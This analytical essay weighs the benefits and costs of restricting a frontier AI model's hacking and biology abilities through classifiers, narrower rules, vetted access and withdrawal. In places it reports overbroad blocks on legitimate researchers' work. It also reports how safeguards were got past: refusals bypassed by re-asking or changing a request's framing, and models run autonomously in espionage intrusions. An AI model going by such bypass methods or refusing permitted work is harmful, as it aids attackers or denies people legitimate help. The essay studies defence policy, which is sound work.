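Anthropic already has much of what it needs for this test, because it added Fable-style safeguards to Opus 4.8 for the public bounty. Running the automated attacker on that version would show how much of the drop from 57% came from the safeguards rather than the change of model. Repeating the run with a narrower rule would show the effect of the rule's breadth. In biology, the test would have to use whole projects, because the broad rule there is meant to stop dangerous work whose individual steps look harmless.

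## What a blocked attacker loses

Even a safeguard that nobody can break prevents an attack only if the attacker has no other tool that works as well. The number of attacks that a restriction prevents is roughly

*N* × *b* × (*F* − *R*)

- *N* is the number of attacks that people would attempt with the model over some period.
- *b* is the share of those attempts that the safeguards block.
- *F* is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the full model's help.
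- *R* is the chance that it succeeds with the best tool the attacker has left.

The remaining tool may be the fallback model, a competitor's model, ordinary hacking software or the attacker's own skill. If the remaining tool works as well as the full model, *F* − *R* is zero and even a perfect classifier prevents nothing. Weighing the benefit against spillover also requires multiplying by the average harm of a successful attack, which is far greater for a pandemic than for a stolen password.

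Anthropic's tests give rough values for every factor except *N*. Its automated attacker completed 5% of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, which suggests that *b* is about 95% for simple tasks and attackers of that skill. Laboratory tests of the full and fallback models give *F* and *R*. Anthropic has not published *N* and can't know it exactly, because it never sees the people who expected a block and didn't try.

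The formula multiplies averages, which can mislead because the people most able to get past a classifier would probably also do the most damage. Blocking 95% of attempts may therefore prevent much less than 95% of the harm.

### Two hacking tests with very different gaps

App users who are blocked fall back to Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8's scores are a natural first estimate of *R*. Mythos 5's scores give *F*.

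The gap is widest on a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. A model receives 50 groups of crashes in Firefox 147 and has to turn one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%, though it often got partway by gaining control of a processor register.

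The gap is much smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description. On Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, in which a model looks for an unknown flaw and develops it as far as possible, the gap is between the other two.

Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts at each kind of task, and that the safeguards block 95% of them. The attempt numbers are invented.

| Task | Mythos 5 (*F*) | Opus 4.8 (*R*) | Successes prevented |
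|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a Firefox crash into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 756 |
| Find an unknown flaw and gain the ability to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 135 |
| Reproduce a known flaw | 83.8% | 78.1% | 54 |

For example, the figure in the first row is 1,000 × 0.95 × (0.884 − 0.088) ≈ 756. A block with the same reliability prevents 14 times as many successes on the Firefox task as on CyberGym.

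This affects how broad a rule needs to be, because real attacks chain such steps together. Suppose an attacker has to reproduce a known flaw and then turn it into an exploit, and that the two test scores are the chances of success at each step. With Mythos 5 for both steps, the attacker succeeds 0.838 × 0.884 ≈ 74% of the time. Using Opus 4.8 for the exploit alone lowers this to 7.4%, and using it for both steps lowers it to 6.9%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from blocking the exploit. Defenders also need to reproduce flaws, and blocking that step too lowers the attacker's success rate by only another half a percentage point.

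Multiplying scores from two unrelated tests is crude, and a broad block might also make the block on exploits harder to bypass. Still, the calculation supports Anthropic's later decision to let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws while continuing to block exploits.

Attackers can narrow the gap by retrying. If each attempt with Opus 4.8 had an independent 8.8% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 60% chance of at least one working exploit. The attempts probably aren't independent, since some crashes are much easier to exploit than others. Retrying would therefore help an attacker who has many flaws to choose from more than an attacker with a single hard flaw, who might fail every time.

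The test conditions also make both models look more capable than they would be in a real attack. Anthropic ran the Firefox test on the browser's JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox that confines a web page's code in the real browser. An attacker would also have to break out of the sandbox, which would lower both success rates. The models started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and Mozilla had fixed the flaws in the next version. CyberGym requires much less than an attack, because a model passes once it has triggered the flaw.

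### When the weaker model has safeguards too

In the table, Opus 4.8 works at its full ability, but it has safeguards of its own. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of its tasks against the model. Some of its failures may have been due to lack of skill. But if the safeguards caused all of them and would also stop 43% of CyberGym attempts, *R* falls from 78.1% to about 45%, and the number of successes prevented on CyberGym rises from 54 to about 373.

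If both models do a task well, restricting the stronger one achieves little unless the weaker one also has good safeguards. On the Firefox task, Opus 4.8's safeguards add little because the model usually fails anyway.

Other companies' models also limit the benefit of restricting Fable 5. In June the effect on exploit-building was small, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 34% of the available steps on ExploitBench, against 40% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for Mythos 5. If a competitor released a model as capable as Mythos 5 with weak safeguards, most of the benefit would disappear immediately.

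### Open-weight models as substitutes

An attacker who doesn't want to work around any company's safeguards can download an open-weight model, whose developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found little resistance when it tested such models for hacking ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

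These models were still much weaker than the leading US models at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 32.2% and 24.4% on ExploitBench. The leading US models, with their safeguards off, averaged 76.2%. They gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 flaws, while the Chinese models did so on none.

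Opus 4.8 scored 40% in Anthropic's own run, which suggests it was still ahead of Kimi K3 at this task, though the test conditions may have differed. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 less capable at hacking than Opus 4.8. The open-weight models didn't refuse, but they were probably a worse substitute than Opus 4.8 for an attacker who needed a new browser exploit in the summer of 2026.

Models such as Kimi K3 were a better substitute for the leading US models in attacks on poorly defended networks. In a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulation had no defenders, so we can infer little from these results about attacks on well-protected companies.

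### How long the gap lasts

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months on an index of general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, covers only hacking and gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

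AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because the tests included fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

In the latest estimate, from October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its index of hacking ability. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that the gap has widened.

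If a lag of four to seven months also applied to Fable 5, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would come out between October 2026 and January 2027. But AISI warns against this kind of forecast. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February 2026 or earlier, and hacking ability jumped in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open-weight developers may take longer to reproduce a jump than to follow gradual progress.

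Open-weight models may already provide part of what a blocked attacker loses. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users in an update. Because a published fix shows where the flaw is, this was an easier starting point than an unexplained crash, and the result can't be compared directly with Opus 4.8's 8.8%. Still, less than five months after Fable 5's launch, anyone with the money and hardware could use a model to write a Firefox exploit without a company monitoring them.

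### What a restriction buys

If open-weight models eventually catch up, a restriction delays attacks instead of preventing them for good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 attempts a month at the Firefox task, and that the gap between the restricted model and the best alternative shrinks steadily from 79.6 points to zero over six months. The average gap is then 39.8 points, and the restriction prevents

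6 × 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.398 ≈ 2,270

successful exploits over the six months, and none after that.

The spillover shrinks too, because an honest security engineer can download the same open-weight model as the attacker. She still loses some time switching tools, and her employer may not allow downloaded models, a restriction the attacker doesn't face. So a restriction whose benefits outweighed its harms at launch can stop being justified even if nobody changes it.

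AISI calls the lag preparation time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models. They can use those models to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have comparable models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners for this purpose, and by June it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations.

After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the fix, test it and get it onto users' machines, and the slowest of these steps determines how much the extra months are worth. As the Firefox result shows, a model can work backwards from a fix once developers publish it in the source code, so the days before users receive the update become the most dangerous. Defenders can shorten that period, but they can do much less about old industrial equipment that nobody updates, for which six months of warning may achieve almost nothing.

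The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to put basic protections in place and to use AI to defend themselves. Organisations don't necessarily need the strongest model to do so. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack by OpenAI's models in July.

The restriction may also lengthen the lag, since a model distilled from Claude learns little of what the classifiers block. The Decoder suggests this may be why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. The US government's science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling Fable 5. But GLM-5.2 scored even lower on ExploitBench, and building exploits may be hard for any developer that is behind. ExploitBench scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

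### What real attackers have used Claude for

The most important row of the table depends on what attackers want from a model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, comparing each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. It found that 560 accounts (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into.

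None of the tests in the table measures malware writing. Programmers wrote plenty of malware before language models, and weaker models can write code too, so *F* − *R* may well be small for much of what these users wanted. If so, restricting the strongest model mainly hinders the smaller number of attackers who need something difficult, such as a new exploit.

The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher also rose, from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A high score is not the same as high uplift, because the score adds points for the attacker's intent and skill, the model's ability to help and the possible damage, but doesn't subtract any for what the attacker could have done with another tool.

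AI may be reducing differences in skill between attackers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Without figures for attackers who don't use AI, it is hard to know how large the difference would otherwise have been.

The account with the highest possible risk score belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025. The attackers connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools and let it run. Claude Code exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and passwords, and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. People set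 the overall direction and did the final data download. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

The state-backed group presumably had skilled hackers of its own, but it still chose Claude, a commercial model whose owner could monitor and ban the group. This suggests that Claude was worth a good deal more to the group than the alternatives in 2025, at least in saved labour. The Claude model it used was much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5.

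### No known attacks with Fable 5

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says the safeguards on those two models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks.

The finding is encouraging, but the public had Fable 5 for only about two of those nine months. Attackers may also have tried it, been blocked by its classifiers and gone back to Opus, or not tried it because Opus was good enough. Some may have misused Fable 5 without Anthropic noticing.

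The cases give some support to the idea that Opus or smaller models were good enough for many purposes, since a block on Fable 5 did not stop two of the groups involved. Anthropic describes a group in China, including two undergraduate students, that had Claude search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. The other group, a Russian-speaking espionage group, had Claude rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it.

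Other attackers wanted something stronger. A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker's stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried at least a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Someone who goes to that much trouble evidently expects *F* − *R* to be large, though this attacker may have been wrong or may have planned to sell the access.

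Banning an account doesn't always undo the damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after the ban. A classifier that stopped the work early would have had more effect, unless the consultant could have built the platform with another model.

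Other companies report similar trends. Google's threat researchers found criminals and state-backed groups using AI at several stages of an attack, including finding flaws and writing malware, and linked some of this activity to China, North Korea and Russia (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI now routine in cyber attacks, Google report finds*). So attackers don't depend on a single company's models, and a restriction at one company will push some of them to another.

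### Why these records can't count prevented attacks

When a classifier blocks a request, the company has a record of the request but not of what the sender did next. The sender might have been an attacker who gave up, an attacker who downloaded Kimi K3 and carried on, or a student who never intended to attack anyone. The record looks the same in each case, so the number of blocked requests could be far larger than the number of attacks prevented.

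Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The number of banned accounts may rise because more people are attacking or because the company has got better at catching them, and it may fall because attackers have left or learned to hide. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, for example, ran attacks for about three weeks on an access key stolen from another company, so their activity appeared under that company's name. The published cases aren't a random sample either, since Anthropic chose the most notable ones for its September report and the most detailed ones for its study of 832 accounts.

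In biology, it is hard even to tell who is an attacker. Anthropic presented five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. All involved working scientists, and the company didn't claim that they intended harm. One scientist asked for help with a grant application for research at a military research institute on altering the chikungunya virus. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anybody meant to turn the research into a weapon.

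### Trials of novice hackers

To estimate uplift, researchers need to compare similar people with and without the model. RAND, an American research institute, ran such a trial for hacking between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). It gave 157 participants three practice attacks to complete, and half could use AI models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

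Access to AI models made little clear difference to how many people completed the attacks. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

Half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. Nobody in the trial was a real criminal, but the trial suggests that the models' built-in refusals slowed people down more often than they stopped them.

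The results were out of date within weeks of publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The models solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that drew on no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

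This was a large change in what AI could do for a novice, but it reduces the benefit of restricting Fable 5 on such tasks. An attacker who can already solve every challenge with Opus 4.6 gains nothing from a stronger model except perhaps speed. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, so an open-weight model might already be able to do the same work, or might soon. However, RAND's challenges had no active defenders, and the stronger model could still help against a company that actively defends its systems.

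### The trial of novices in biology

The largest published trial in biology also found no clear effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed 153 people with minimal laboratory experience as they worked on five laboratory tasks between June and August 2025. Together, the tasks model reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. The investigators were blinded and registered their analysis plan before they learned the results.

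Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had the internet alone (*P* = 0.759). One more success in the language-model group would have made the two rates almost equal.

With so few successes, the trial leaves a wide range of possibilities open. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

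or 3.8 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 9 points worse with AI to about 6 points better. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to almost 13%. This approximation is rough for such small counts, but the trial clearly can't rule out an effect that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group.

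The trial does make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned most novices into competent virologists, because at least 87% of novices would have failed even at the top of that interval. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions about those models, that anybody with a chatbot could make a virus.

The result is much weaker evidence about Fable 5. The hacking trial shows how quickly such a result can become outdated, although biology may change more slowly. Claude Code could carry out RAND's attacks by itself, but a person still has to do laboratory work by hand, and a better model can only partly make up for poor manual skill.

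The participants also differed from the well-funded expert teams that the broad biology rule is meant to hinder. Experts might gain more from a model than novices, because they can recognise its good suggestions and have the laboratory skills whose absence stopped most of the novices. They might also gain less, because they already know much of what it would tell them. Anthropic's own tests with experts were too small to settle this.

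The trial could not measure *F* − *R* for Fable 5, however precise it was, because it compared AI with the internet. A scientist blocked by Fable 5 can still use Opus and open-weight models. On Anthropic's life-science benchmarks, Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by only about 5.5 points on average. If a similar gap held for a weapons project, each block would lower the team's chance of success by about 5 points. That is much smaller than the gap on the Firefox test, but a single success could cause a pandemic.

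## Narrower rules, vetted access and withdrawal of a whole model

The benefit of blocking a request varies greatly by task, so a rule that covers a whole field blocks many requests for almost no benefit. A developer can instead judge each request by its content, retrain the classifier on a narrower rule, or lift the restriction for users it has vetted. By contrast, a US government order in June 2026 cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

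| Approach | What it requires | Whom it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each request by content | Ratings that experts agree on and a system can assign | Anyone asking for something dangerous, whatever the reason | Attackers can split a project into harmless-looking requests |
| Classifier with a narrow rule | Good detection near the boundary | Attackers, and people who work close to the boundary | It misses dangerous work that nobody listed |
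| Domain-wide classifier | Recognising the subject | Nearly everybody in the field | Almost all the people it stops are harmless |
| Vetted access | Identity checks, evidence of past work, monitoring | Attackers, and honest people who can't prove their case | A dishonest or stolen account gets most of the model's abilities |
| Withdrawal | A decision by the company or a government | Every user | Attackers switch to other models |

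### Judging a request by its content

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each security request on five properties:

- Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk is how much harm that attack could do, allowing for how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
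- Technical complexity is how much security expertise the answer would contain.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve somebody's security.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often honest people ask for this kind of thing.

The experts who rated the example requests ignored any reason the user gave. In one ordinary request, a company wants a script that finds common misconfigurations in its own cloud accounts, so it can check whether its detection tools flag them. In a clearly offensive request, a user asks the model to log in to a group of servers and use all their computing power to mine cryptocurrency, under names that blend in with the existing software.

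| Property | Checking cloud settings | Hidden mining |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Main part of the work | Main part of the work |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | 3–10 years' experience | 3–10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | Moderate | Negligible |
| Expected frequency | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

These two requests differ on the other ratings, but a rule based only on how much of an attack the model would perform would treat them alike, because an intruder could use the first script too.

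The developer still has to decide which ratings to allow. Each property has four or five levels, which makes 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 1,600 combinations, and Linder and colleagues offer three sample policies as decision trees. They describe the strictest as allowing only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit, so it should allow the cloud script and refuse the mining. But in one of their tables, that policy refuses a request with low risk and moderate benefit. It also refuses a review of a network configuration file, although they rate the review's defensive benefit as significant. They say this policy would block many useful requests.

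Ignoring the stated reason makes decisions more consistent. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests to collect stored passwords and delete the logs, changing only the introductory text. The models refused one and carried out the other. Ignoring the reason would also have helped the students in the defence competition, whom models refused more often when they said they were authorised. But it can't help a hired tester, because she asks for the same actions as an intruder and so gets the same ratings.

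Nobody has tested the framework as a safeguard. Its designers looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the properties until they found no more obvious pairs, so the five properties can separate the examples the experts thought of. The designers did not train a classifier to assign the ratings or measure how many attackers and defenders each policy would stop. They also found the frequency ratings highly subjective and recommend basing them on real data, which a developer could take from its own traffic.

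The framework rates one request at a time. An attacker who splits a job into small steps, as the espionage group GTG-1002 did in 2025, could get a low rating for each step. Linder and colleagues therefore call the framework necessary but not sufficient, and suggest combining it with monitoring across requests and different policies for verified users.

### How later releases moved the line

Anthropic has narrowed its rules mainly by retraining classifiers. It first tested cybersecurity safeguards that block requests on Opus 4.7, which is weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reports that the company wanted to learn from their use before releasing a stronger model widely. Two months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with much broader restrictions.

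Opus 5, released in July, changed which requests are restricted in cybersecurity and biology. It lets users scan source code for flaws but passes requests to build exploits or break into systems to another model. It answers biology questions itself. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training. On the Intelligence Index, Opus 5 scored 61 and Fable 5 with fallback scored 60, so a model can apparently match Fable 5's general capability while being, in Anthropic's judgement, less dangerous in biology.

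Fable 5.1 interrupted users much less than Fable 5 did at launch. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, it passes dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, which has no biology fallback, so it must still interrupt biologists more than Opus 5 does. Opus 5.5, released in September, kept a strict block on cyberattacks. In a test of 50 attempts at multi-stage hacking tasks, its ordinary safeguards stopped every one at the first prompt.

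In November, Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 and about 40% fewer biology requests. If these cuts came on top of the earlier ones, the blocks remaining from launch would be

- cybersecurity: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%
- biology: 0.15 × 0.6 = 9%

These are rough figures, because Anthropic measured the cuts on different groups of users and products.

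The cuts also suggest which field causes most of the interruptions. Blocks overall fell by about 55%. If all of them came from these two fields, and a share *w* of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, then

60*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 55,

which gives *w* = 0.75. By this estimate three quarters of the blocks were in cybersecurity, although the rule in biology was the broader one. Blocks on distillation and AI development would change the result somewhat.

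The first biology restrictions were too broad for ordinary use, as Anthropic's decision to rewrite the rule in August shows. The change in Opus 5 is weaker evidence about the June rule, because Anthropic applied a different rule to a model it considered less dangerous. In cybersecurity, Anthropic changed both the rule and the classifier for Fable 5.1, so it is hard to tell whether the first restrictions were too broad or detection improved. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, which would be consistent with either better detection or the removal of blocks that had never stopped an attack.

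Block counts can also fall because users leave. In October, Anthropic opened its stronger models to many more verified security professionals, who had probably triggered a large share of the blocks. If they stopped using Fable for security work, the count would fall even if the classifier stayed the same. Anthropic could separate these causes by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored conversations and having experts mark which newly allowed requests the old rule was meant to stop.

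### How vetted access works

Narrowing a rule can't help people whose legitimate work looks exactly like an attack. Anthropic set up the Cyber Verification Program for them in April 2026, alongside Project Glasswing. The program let individual professionals and companies apply for fewer blocks on Opus 4.7.

Glasswing began with about 50 members. It expanded to roughly 200 in June, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that the new members came from 15 countries. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into one with three tiers. The table combines the conditions, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), with results from the test on multi-stage hacking.

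| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Also authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Also authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
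| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Hacking attempts that succeeded | 4 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 67.6% (no safeguards) |

The test gave Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards for Defense Access blocked 46 of the 50 attempts at some point, while those for Red Team Access blocked none. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the success rate with Red Team Access was practically the same as without safeguards.

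An attacker who got into the middle tier would therefore succeed about 8.5 times as often on these tasks as one in the lowest tier, which is a good reason for the slower review. So preventing misuse in the middle tier depends mostly on the vetting, although Anthropic still blocks some actions there, such as deploying ransomware.

For Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and confirms security practices such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and evidence of testing work. An established firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller one needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, and a report or client reference from the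 past twelve months.

The rules on keys and devices address a weakness of any such scheme, that criminals can steal an approved account. Affiliates of ShinyHunters stole another company's access key, and a few hundred approved organisations are obvious targets. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*, Andrew Rubin, who runs the security firm Illumio, expected attackers to ignore restrictions at the interface and "go straight after the capability itself".

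Approved users must have permission for each system they test, but the model can't confirm it, so Anthropic also has to trust them on this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The programme therefore requires data retention and, by default, human review of suspicious activity. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

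Anthropic's published targets cover how quickly it aims to decide, but not how many applicants it approves. One researcher reported in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) that he or she was approved about three hours after being blocked. That was in the spring, under the simpler scheme, and successful applicants are more likely to write about the process than those still waiting.

Vetted access has probably helped defenders a good deal. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July. According to ETV Bharat, this total comes from 33 reports by only some of the partners, who classified their findings differently. Other tools would have found some of these flaws, so the total doesn't show how many of the discoveries depended on Mythos.

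### Biology and OpenAI's scheme

Biologists got a similar programme later. At launch, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed and its cybersecurity safeguards still in place. It named the scheme the Life Sciences Verification Program. In September researchers still needed an invitation to join, but by November organisations could apply. Verification in one field doesn't carry over to the other, so a security firm in the top tier is still subject to the biology classifiers. A laboratory that studies both pathogens and the security of its own equipment may need to apply twice.

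OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber, which let programmers who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex regain it. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who joined OpenAI's programme as an individual, describes Anthropic's as similar. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a later model for security work, to vetted users. The rerouted Codex user still faced interruptions after verification, and Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block work their tier allows.

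### Data retention

Everyone who used Fable 5 had to accept that their conversations would be kept for 30 days, even those that had nothing to do with security or biology. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looked at the stored conversations, to delete them after the 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on them. It wanted the data both for detecting attacks and for finding false positives.

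iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* notes that paying customers of earlier models could opt out of retention, an option that regulated industries need. A hospital or bank that must opt out might have been unable to use Fable 5 at all, even for work that no classifier would have stopped. Opus 5 did not require retention, so these customers had a strong alternative from July.

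Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also raises the concern that the government could see conversations kept for safety monitoring. Anthropic's promise about employees doesn't rule this out, because a court or agency could demand data that the company would otherwise use only for safety.

The condition initially defeated the purpose of verification for security professionals. Anthropic's first application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. By July, Anthropic allowed those using its API to set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Since October, organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos have been able to join for internal use without giving up the exemption.

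Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is meant to resolve the conflict. Automated monitoring looks for misuse across many requests, while the conversations stay in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic started a public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*) and limits the system to eligible organisations. The arrangement suits a company worried about a rogue employee or a stolen key, but it seems less suited to catching a customer that is itself the attacker.

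### Who is left out

Many critics of vetted access think it favours large, established organisations in friendly countries, and some suspect a commercial motive. The current rules partly support the charge of favouritism. Independent testers can't get Red Team Access, however experienced they are, and a new firm has to wait a year unless it has an accreditation or a credited discovery. From the early approvals, AppSec Santa had the impression that Anthropic looked for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as conference talks or published flaws. Beginners have none of these, and may find them harder to earn without the stronger model.

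Approved companies that sell security tools need further permission before they use the model on a client's behalf. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

Nationality matters most for the highest tier, Specialized Access, because Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. A European grid operator that wants its own staff to run the most dangerous tests therefore depends on a foreign government's cooperation, though Anthropic says most operators need only Defense Access. According to Blockport, Anthropic can also ban accounts that try to connect from unsupported locations, which leaves honest researchers there with no way to apply.

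Anthropic has responded mostly by widening its lowest access tier and by providing security results instead of model access. Open-source maintainers, bug hunters and individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, even with just an individual subscription. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Since October it has also offered open-source projects free, regular scans with its strongest models. Anthropic (2026) describes a programme that sends engineers to defenders of critical infrastructure.

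A scan is a sensible compromise because it gives the maintainer a list of flaws in her own project without giving anyone a general hacking tool. But she can't direct the search or ask the model to test whether a flaw is exploitable. Claude Enterprise customers can run similar scans with Mythos without joining the verification programme, though that helps only organisations that pay for the plan.

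What an excluded defender loses therefore depends on her work. In a test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, 81.3%. By the formula used earlier for the biology benchmarks, Mythos 5.2 found at least

(0.896 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) ≈ 44%

of the flaws that Opus 5.5 missed. A maintainer who gets a free scan loses little of this. An independent tester whose job is to break into clients' systems keeps neither the stronger model nor Anthropic's permission to do that work with a weaker one.

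Vetting has to exclude some applicants, because a scheme that accepts everyone also gives attackers access. The ban on individuals in the middle tier is harder to defend, since Anthropic already checks individuals' identity for the lowest tier and accepts professional certificates from small firms. Anthropic may worry that a tester working alone has nobody to supervise her or secure her devices. A sponsor, such as a client who confirms the test and its limits, could partly address that concern.

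### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited national security and used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The bypass that Amazon's researchers had found prompted the order.

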